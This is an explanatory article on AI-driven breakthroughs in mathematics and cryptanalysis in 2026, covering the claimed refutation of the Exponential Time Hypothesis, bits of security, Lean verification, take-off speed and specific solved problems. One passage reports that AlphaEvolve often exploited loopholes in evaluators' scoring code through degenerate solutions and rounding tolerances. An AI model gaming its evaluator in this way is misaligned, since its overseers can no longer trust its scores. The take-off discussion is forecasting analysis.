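# Can AI make sudden algorithmic breakthroughs in mathematics and cryptanalysis, and how does take-off speed matter?

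## What counts as a discontinuous breakthrough, and what is take-off speed?

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method, or a proof that one exists, that improves on the best known method by much more than usual. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which theorists had based many claims that particular problems are hard. A day later, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that an input would need 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long, before the new algorithm did anything cleverer than try every possibility. The algorithm therefore tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's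 memory.

So AI overturned a central belief about computation without making any calculation faster in practice. Whether that was a sudden leap depends on what you measure. The same problem arises with AI's results against encryption and with forecasts of AI progress.

### Running time, in theory and in practice

Computer scientists usually describe an algorithm's efficiency by its asymptotic running time, which is how the number of steps grows as the input grows, ignoring constant factors. If the input size n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, an algorithm that takes n^2 steps goes from about one million steps to about four million. This is polynomial growth, because the number of steps is a fixed power of n. An algorithm that takes n^(log2 n) steps goes from 2^100 to 2^121, roughly two million times as many. Theorists call this quasi-polynomial growth. An algorithm with exponential growth that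 takes 2^n steps goes from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048, which is the square of the original number.

A move from exponential to quasi-polynomial time is therefore an enormous theoretical gain, but it may have no practical use. An algorithm that still needs 2^100 steps would take some 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of at most three variables each can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. Exhaustive search over n variables takes 2^n trials. As Cook (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, an algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 replaces the 2 with the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables, that reduces the work from 2^100 steps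 to about 2^69, which the same supercomputer would finish in under 15 minutes. This large practical speed-up left the hypothesis untouched because the growth is still exponential.

The 2026 algorithm is the opposite. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponent in the algorithm's running time as proportional to n multiplied by log log n/√(log n). That fraction approaches zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and hidden constants ignored, it equals 1 when n is 65,536 and is still one half when n is 2^256, a 78-digit number.

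A galactic algorithm is faster than its alternatives only on inputs too large ever to occur. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) treats such algorithms as a symptom of a field that has lost sight of its purpose. In 1965, Jack Edmonds described a matching algorithm as "good" because it was faster than listing every possibility, and he warned against turning the idea into a rigid criterion. His successors nevertheless made polynomial time the criterion, even though it includes useless running times such as n^1000.

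The complaint is fair as far as practical use goes, but researchers valued the Exponential Time Hypothesis because it implied other results. If it held, no algorithm could beat certain speeds at, for example, finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network. Those conditional proofs now start from a false premise. A galactic algorithm can therefore remove a reason for believing that a problem is hard without making the problem any easier to solve for now. This matters to anyone who relies on encryption, which depends on the belief that certain problems are hard.

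### What it means to weaken a cryptographic scheme

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break cryptographic schemes by exploiting their mathematics rather than bugs in their software. Cryptanalysts measure a scheme's strength in bits of security. A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k operations, so each bit lost halves the attacker's work.

At 128 bits, a common target, the supercomputer above would need about ten trillion years. Suppose that someone finds an attack at 120 bits. It is 256 times faster than the old one, and cryptographers would call the scheme broken in the academic sense, but the attack would still take some 42 billion years. At 60 bits it would take about a second. The word "break" covers both cases, and a report of one tells the reader little until the number of bits comes with it. (An attack may also need more memory or more intercepted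 data than anyone could collect, which the count of operations leaves out.)

The number also depends on the best *known* attack, so a new algorithm can lower it suddenly with no change to the scheme.

What an attacker gains depends on the type of scheme:

- In a **secret-key cipher**, sender and receiver share one key, and the cipher scrambles the message in repeated rounds. Confidence in it rests mostly on years of failed attacks.
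- In **public-key encryption**, the recipient publishes one key, with which anyone can lock a message, and keeps private the other key, which unlocks it. This lets strangers set up a secure connection. An attacker who defeats it can also read old traffic, if somebody stored it.
- With a **digital signature**, the holder of a private key attaches a value to a document, and anyone can check that value with the public key. An attacker who defeats the scheme can forge, for instance by passing off malicious software as a genuine update.

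Most public-key encryption and signature schemes each depend on the difficulty of one mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. A better algorithm for that problem weakens every scheme built on it at once. A large quantum computer would make factoring easy, so standards bodies are replacing the older schemes with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that are, as far as anyone knows, hard even for quantum computers.

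### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Many of the 2026 results came with proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated in the file follows from the definitions and axioms.

People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) pointed out the day after OpenAI's announcement. For example, a programmer might set out to prove that a method sorts every list, but mistakenly define "list" so that only the empty list qualifies. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. Checking for such mistakes is much less work than checking a long proof, because a reader needs to study only the statement and the definitions it uses. Szeider did this for the refutation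 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

A Lean check also doesn't establish whether an idea is new, whether an algorithm is practical or whether anyone understands why the proof works. OpenAI described its own manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the study of them. Attacks on encryption often need a different check. If an attack takes little enough computation to run, researchers can confirm that it works by using it to recover a key or forge a signature. Nobody can run an attack that takes 2^100 operations, so reviewers have to examine the argument and test its parts on smaller versions of the scheme.

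### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts proposed a measure of suddenness in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which studied past technologies to judge how likely AI is to advance abruptly. It defines a discontinuity as progress far above what one would have expected from extrapolation, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new design now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a discontinuity robust if it judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

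How discontinuous a breakthrough appears can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend and on what is measured. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally treated earlier trends as either linear or exponential. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, with the growth rate itself rising. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign of progress in energy per dollar.

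Mathematics raises a further difficulty, because a theorem is either proved or not. A count that goes from zero to one has no earlier rate of progress, so any first step would amount to infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside for this reason. Applying the definition to a proof or an algorithm therefore requires a quantity that people were already improving, such as the exponent in a running time or the bits of security of a cipher. The same result can be discontinuous by one measure and not by another. For 3-SAT, the constant that multiplies n in the exponent of the running time had fallen slowly for decades, and in 2026 it suddenly became possible to make it as small as one likes, but the largest formula that a computer can solve in a day did not change.

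### Take-off speed

Take-off speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. The best-known classification comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, sets out the stages through which Bostrom imagines machine intelligence passing: human level, then a "crossover" after which most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself, then parity with all of human civilisation, then "strong superintelligence". The move from human level to superintelligence is a slow take-off if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. (A take-off of a few weeks has no name.)

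These categories are hard to apply because nobody has agreed on what would mark the start or finish of take-off. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. As AI Impacts quotes it, take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The idea is that very powerful AI would transform the economy before even more powerful AI arrived.

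"Slow" is relative here, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades. A take-off that counts as slow by Christiano's test could also be over within a few years, which would make it moderate in Bostrom's scheme, so two people who expect a slow take-off may have quite different futures in mind. One weakness of the test is that output can lag behind technology, so AI could become dangerous inside a laboratory, or in the hands of an army, before economic growth sped up.

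Neither definition requires a discontinuity. The usual reason for expecting a fast take-off is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods used to build AI and each gain helps to produce the next. But AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no single leap.

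### Three kinds of jump

When people say that AI has made a sudden leap, they may mean a jump in a result, in the ability of AI systems, or in the danger to the world. Each can happen without the others, as a hypothetical cipher called Larch illustrates.

Larch began with 128 bits of security, and ten years of cryptanalysis reduced that to 126. Then a company tries last year's AI model on Larch, which nobody had thought to do, and the model finds an attack at 104 bits. At the old rate of one bit every five years, those 22 bits would have taken 110 years, so this is a large discontinuity in the result, even though the model is no more capable than it was the day before. Larch's users are still safe, because the attack would take a supercomputer more than 600,000 years.

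The next year, the company trains a model that does in an hour what took its predecessor a month. The company keeps the model on an isolated machine and has it work only on Larch. The model finds nothing better, because the attack at 104 bits is already the best possible. This jump in ability changes neither the results nor the danger to anyone outside the company.

Meanwhile, a manufacturer builds a weakened version of Larch into the drug pumps of every large hospital. Cryptanalysts have known for years that this version has 50 bits of security, few enough for a rented server to break it in a day or two. The danger jumps on the day the pumps go into service, without any new mathematics or AI.

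In practice, a jump in AI ability, a surprising result and a security threat often occur together. A jump in ability would normally make the other two more likely, but that causal claim needs its own evidence. A surprising theorem may come from a more capable model, a larger budget or a question that nobody had given a machine before. Whether it endangers anyone depends on the resources an attack would require and on who still uses the affected cryptographic scheme.

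## How do AI systems find proofs and algorithms?

AI systems make most of their mathematical discoveries by trial and error. A model proposes an answer, a check shows whether it is any good, and the result guides the next attempt. The proposal may be a program, a single step of a formal proof or a complete argument in prose, and each needs a different check.

### Evolving programs

In evolutionary program search, the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each candidate. A language model reads a few of the best programs so far and proposes changes to their code. The evaluator scores the changed programs, the best ones join the pool for the next round, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. The pool also keeps some unusual programs with middling scores, because a pool of near-copies soon stops improving.

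Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that this method could produce new mathematics. Its system FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, looked for large sets of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. FunSearch could change only one short function and used millions of suggestions from its language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of code and can work with only thousands of suggestions.

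The best-known result in Novikov and colleagues' *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on blocks of numbers, so one can treat a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks and apply the method twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For matrices of complex numbers, no method that works on blocks had beaten 49 until AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48.

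AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. Each method corresponds to a way of writing one fixed three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, with one multiplication per piece. The program searches for the pieces by gradual numerical adjustment. The evaluator ran each version of the program from many random starting points and recorded the smallest number of pieces it reached and how often it reached that number. Once the search had produced exact values, anyone could confirm the method by multiplying out the 48 products and comparing the result with the schoolbook formula.

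The improvement broke a record that had stood for 56 years, but it saves only about 2% of the multiplications. Applied recursively to blocks of a matrix, it lowers the exponent in the running time from about 2.807 to 2.792. Theorists already had algorithms with exponents below 2.38, though those are faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice.

The method's results depend on the quality of its evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it often exploited loopholes in their scoring code, for example by submitting degenerate solutions or relying on a tolerance for rounding errors. The problem also needs a score that can rise gradually, as in a search for a bigger set or a shorter procedure. There is no obvious way to score half a proof.

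### Learning from a proof checker

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, gets around this with reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a reward when an attempt succeeds and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The reward comes from the proof checker Lean.

To prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n^2, for example, AlphaProof starts with the claim displayed as a goal in Lean and proposes a command, such as "use induction on n". Lean carries out the command and returns two smaller goals, which are to prove the claim for n = 0 and to prove that if it holds for any n, it also holds for n + 1. If a command is invalid, Lean returns an error. When no goals remain, the proof is complete and AlphaProof receives a reward. Each command carries a small penalty, so shorter proofs receive a higher reward. AlphaProof searches through many sequences of commands, much as a chess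 program searches through moves.

Training of this kind needs far more formal problems than people have written. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how a language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many were mistranslated, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still train on them, and it was rewarded for disproving a statement as well as for proving it. When a problem was very hard, the system generated variants of it and trained on those before returning to the original.

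At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on a single problem, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

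### Reasoning models, alone and in teams

Much of the work in 2026 came from general reasoning models, which are language models trained to work at length on problems of any kind. They write arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, run code to test examples and search the literature. They don't always need an elaborate setup. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

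Other systems add a critic. In Google DeepMind's Aletheia, one component drafts a solution, a second looks for errors and a third revises the draft. A proof checker can also do some of this checking. Anthropic reports that its model Claude seems to write partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations.

Larger teams have to divide the work and keep track of it, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how hard that is. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising the proof meant writing out every step in Lean, including steps mathematicians skip and results they only cite.

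Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab, which describes it as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which unproved pieces were ready for work. Each statement had a plain English description so agents could find and reuse one another's results. In 11 days in August 2026, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of code and proved about 30,300 theorems. The final proof uses 29,500 of them. One researcher gave occasional directions, such as which major theorem to finish next.

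Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents and a newer model, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one agent led 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work, and a grader checked their submissions. The run took 28.7 hours, generated about a third as much text as the first project and produced a proof one-seventh as long. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the new team started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements needed and 47 lemmas from the first project.

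The company Axiom Math took on an even longer proof. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, like the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them fills about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 authors. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and obtained 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work turned up many small errors, as well as 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one. It also produced a new result in group theory.

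Still, people had already found both proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, called Anthropic's work extraordinary as formalisation, but The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. A known proof also makes it much easier for agents to work together, because they can split it into parts and be fairly confident that each part is true. On an open problem, many agents may spend hours trying to prove a lemma that is false.

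### What it takes to check an answer

All these methods work only if checking an attempt takes much less effort than discovering a solution. Suppose one in 300 of a model's attempts at a problem succeeds. If a computer can check each attempt in a minute, finding a success takes about five hours of checking. If an expert needs a day to read each attempt, it takes more than a working year.

The easiest results to check are counterexamples that can be computed. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Lander and Parkin refuted this with one equation: 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5. Anyone with a calculator can confirm it without knowing how they found it. A cryptographic attack is nearly as easy to check if it can be run. Anthropic demonstrated its 2026 attack on a weakened version of the signature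 scheme HAWK by running it, but its attack on a reduced version of the cipher AES needs too much computation for anyone to run.

Lean can check almost any theorem if someone writes the proof out formally, but checking a huge proof takes a powerful computer. Buzzard recalls in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that his own machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof and that Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

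Checking that the formal statement is the right one ranges from trivial to very laborious. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines, and an automatic comparison showed that Anthropic's version matched the one in Lean's standard library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups among them, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. This is reasonable because if a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. But an error that made the theorem easier to prove, such as defining a family of groups too broadly, could go undetected.

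Expert reading is the slowest check. Wiles presented his proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took him a year to repair. But only readers can judge whether an idea will be useful elsewhere.

### Checking becomes the scarce step

OpenAI's October release shows that AI can produce proofs faster than people can check them. One referee spending a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need nearly 14 years. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Buzzard points out in a post that in around 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem of its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. By mid-November the company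 had retracted three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, over a sign error.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it. That process depends on human attention, and they expect a flood of unread manuscripts to overwhelm it.

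Attention is limited, but "noise" is a poor description of results that Lean has checked. A sound formal proof spares referees the most tedious part of their job, looking for errors, which is why Buzzard expects automatic formalisation to lighten their load. A formal proof does not supply understanding, however. A group of mathematicians who advise on AI wrote in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that authors should understand and verify their own arguments, and noted that AI can now produce arguments that its user can neither understand nor verify.

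Faster formalisation alone isn't enough, because others also have to be able to build on the code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large, coordinated effort but think rushing to formalise everything would more likely than not do lasting damage. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from 32 mathematicians, also calls for subject experts to guide the building of formal libraries and for formal proof to supplement existing practice.

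### Successes per attempt

A list of solved problems is weak evidence of ability unless we also know how many problems were tried. A company that attempts 4,000 problems and publishes only its 372 successes produces the same list as one that attempts 372 and solves them all.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That suggests a success rate of very roughly 9%, because groups and problems may not match one to one and some of the manuscripts offer partial solutions.

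Earlier in the year, Feng and colleagues published a much fuller account in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). They ran Aletheia on 700 questions listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An automatic filter cut down the output, and people graded 200 candidate answers. Even after the filtering, 137 of these were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős had meant, often because the wording allowed a trivial reading. Of the remaining 13, eight were answers to questions that had already been solved in the literature. That left five apparently new answers, under 1% of the 700 questions.

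Rates like these aren't comparable across systems, because they depend heavily on who chose the problems and what counted as success. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 problems and beat it on about 20%, but those problems suited a system that needs a numerical score. The time allowed also matters. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover had solved eight of the 12 problems on the Putnam, a very hard university contest, by the end of the competition. It solved the other four over the following days.

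The fairest figures come from tests whose questions outsiders set in advance. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions. The score still depended on expert judgment. OpenAI at first thought six of its ten answers were probably right, but lowered the number to five after outside mathematicians examined them.

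## Which open problems in mathematics has AI solved?

In July 2025 the best AI systems could solve five of the six problems on an exam for gifted school students. By the end of November 2026, AI had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, shown that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists and proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### From exam questions to open problems

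Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, which roughly a tenth of contestants receive. The models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, people had to translate the problems into a formal language for AlphaProof, which took up to three days to solve one.

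Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, told Scientific American that one way to see the progress is by how long a task takes a person. Less than two years before, his team had often been thinking about grade-school problems, which a good mathematician reads and solves in a second or two. An olympiad contestant has 90 minutes per problem on average.

Still, every olympiad problem already has a solution that needs only school methods. An open problem may need a method that nobody has invented, or the statement to be proved may be false. The gold medals were good evidence that models could reason correctly for an hour or more, but weak evidence that they could do research.

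Research results from the same period were modest. When mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, it made small improvements to the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. That October, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It had found solutions that people had already published, and Weil deleted his post after a backlash, which eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 also gave mixed results, as Howlett reported at the time in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026).

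The first clear success on a famous problem came on May 20, 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface.

A square grid gives most points many partners if its scale is right. Each point has four neighbours at a distance of one step but 12 at a distance of five steps, because one can go five steps straight along or, since 3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2, three across and four up. If five steps make one unit, most points in a large grid have 12 partners. If 65 steps make one unit, they have 36. Bigger grids allow more partners, but the number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which the average number of partners grows like a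 small fixed power of n.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof, according to *OpenAI's AI disproved an 80-year Erdős conjecture* (2026). OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. It was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one.

### The Jacobian conjecture, with the calculation

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps are easy to undo. For example, if a map sends (x, y) to (x + y^2, y), subtracting the square of the second output from the first recovers x. The inverse is also a polynomial map.

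In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed a test for when such an inverse exists. It uses the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point and is negative if the map also turns the region into its mirror image. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible close to that point, so two different inputs near it never give the same output. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains that the reverse also holds for polynomial maps. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse.

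The conjecture is clearly true with one variable, because a curve with the same slope everywhere is a straight line. With more variables, the map might overlap itself, like the ramp of a multi-storey car park drawn on a floor plan. Two cars close together on the ramp always have different positions on the plan, but a car one level up can have the same position as a car below it. The conjecture amounts to the claim that a polynomial map with a constant determinant never overlaps itself like this.

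On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a map that does. He had used Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts, and said that the model had been working during that day's World Cup final. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question. The map, which *One Tiny Map* gives in full, takes x, y and z and returns three outputs:

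- First: (1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second: y + 3x(1 + xy)^2 z + 3xy^2 (4 + 3xy)
- Third: 2x − 3x^2 y − x^3 z

For the first input, (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y is zero. This leaves only the z in the first line, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0).

Now try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The outputs are:

- First: (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
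- Second: −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- Third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

This is the same output as before, and the input (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives it. An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to three different inputs, so there is no inverse.

The determinant equals −2 everywhere, which is easiest to see at points where x = 0. There, the third output changes at a rate of 2 as x varies and at a rate of 0 as y or z varies. The second changes at a rate of 1 with y and 0 with z, and the first changes at a rate of 1 with z. The determinant is therefore the product of the three nonzero rates, 2 × 1 × 1, with a minus sign because the variables appear in reverse order. At other points, many more terms have to cancel, but computer algebra software does the calculation almost instantly.

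People checked the map within hours, and some published a Lean verification on the day of the announcement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) later confirmed it in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean. The map also refutes the conjecture for four or more variables, since one can leave the extra variables unchanged. It does not settle the case of two variables.

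### Ten results in August, 372 in October

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation in total at OpenAI's prices, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. None of the problems was among the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

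By early October OpenAI had solved one of those as well. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations for the flow of a fluid always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, or whether a smooth flow can break down. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled, but that the heroes were Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy the AI work relied on. Scientific American reported that the problem is solved as written, with a caveat about whether the official wording captures the question mathematicians had in mind. (A rival team, also using AI, had solved several closely related problems, and a dispute over credit followed.)

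According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the 722 manuscripts followed on October 6, with 372 results by OpenAI's count and 377 by Quanta's. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost of that very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

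OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most of the results are general proofs, while 78 are counterexamples like the Jacobian map. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results comparable to work that wins a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize for mathematicians under 40.

The manuscripts also depend on one another. For example, the sign error behind the three retractions invalidated an argument in one manuscript and therefore a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level.

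A more important chain of dependent results involves Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One manuscript extends this to solutions in fractions, but its proof fails if either of two other new results from the same release is wrong. Nobody had confirmed those two results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

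Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors people had found, and most of the manuscripts had had few readers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion".

### The local smoothing conjecture

On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991.

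The conjecture concerns waves. When a low, gentle circular ripple on a pond travels inwards, it briefly forms a tall, sharp peak at the centre. At that instant the wave is much rougher than it was at the start. But the peak lasts only a moment, so the wave looks considerably smoother when averaged over a period of time than at its roughest instant. Sogge conjectured exactly how much smoother averaging makes it.

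In 2020, Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang published a proof for waves on a flat surface. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in all dimensions, along with two other well-known conjectures.

One of these is the Kakeya conjecture. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction. In the 1920s Abram Besicovitch showed that such a set can have zero area, because the segments can overlap heavily. The conjecture is that the set must still have full dimension, so, roughly, it cannot be as thin as a curve in the plane or a surface in space. The conjecture is connected to waves because a wave can travel along a narrow tube. If tubes pointing in many directions could crowd into too small a space, waves along them would reinforce one another for too long, and averaging over time would not smooth them enough. So local smoothing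 implies the Kakeya conjecture. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025.

The other is Elias Stein's restriction conjecture, a statement about how strongly waves of certain frequencies can concentrate. Mathematicians had long known that local smoothing would imply both conjectures, so proving it was the more ambitious goal. OpenAI left outside experts to study the proof, as it did with its other results that day.

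### Yang–Mills theory: half of a prize problem

The third result is in mathematical physics. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a new type of theory that generalises electromagnetism. Light carries no electric charge, so two beams pass through each other. In a Yang–Mills theory, the particles that carry the force also carry the charge it acts on, so they push and pull on one another. The strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, works like this. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains why the theory later became important.

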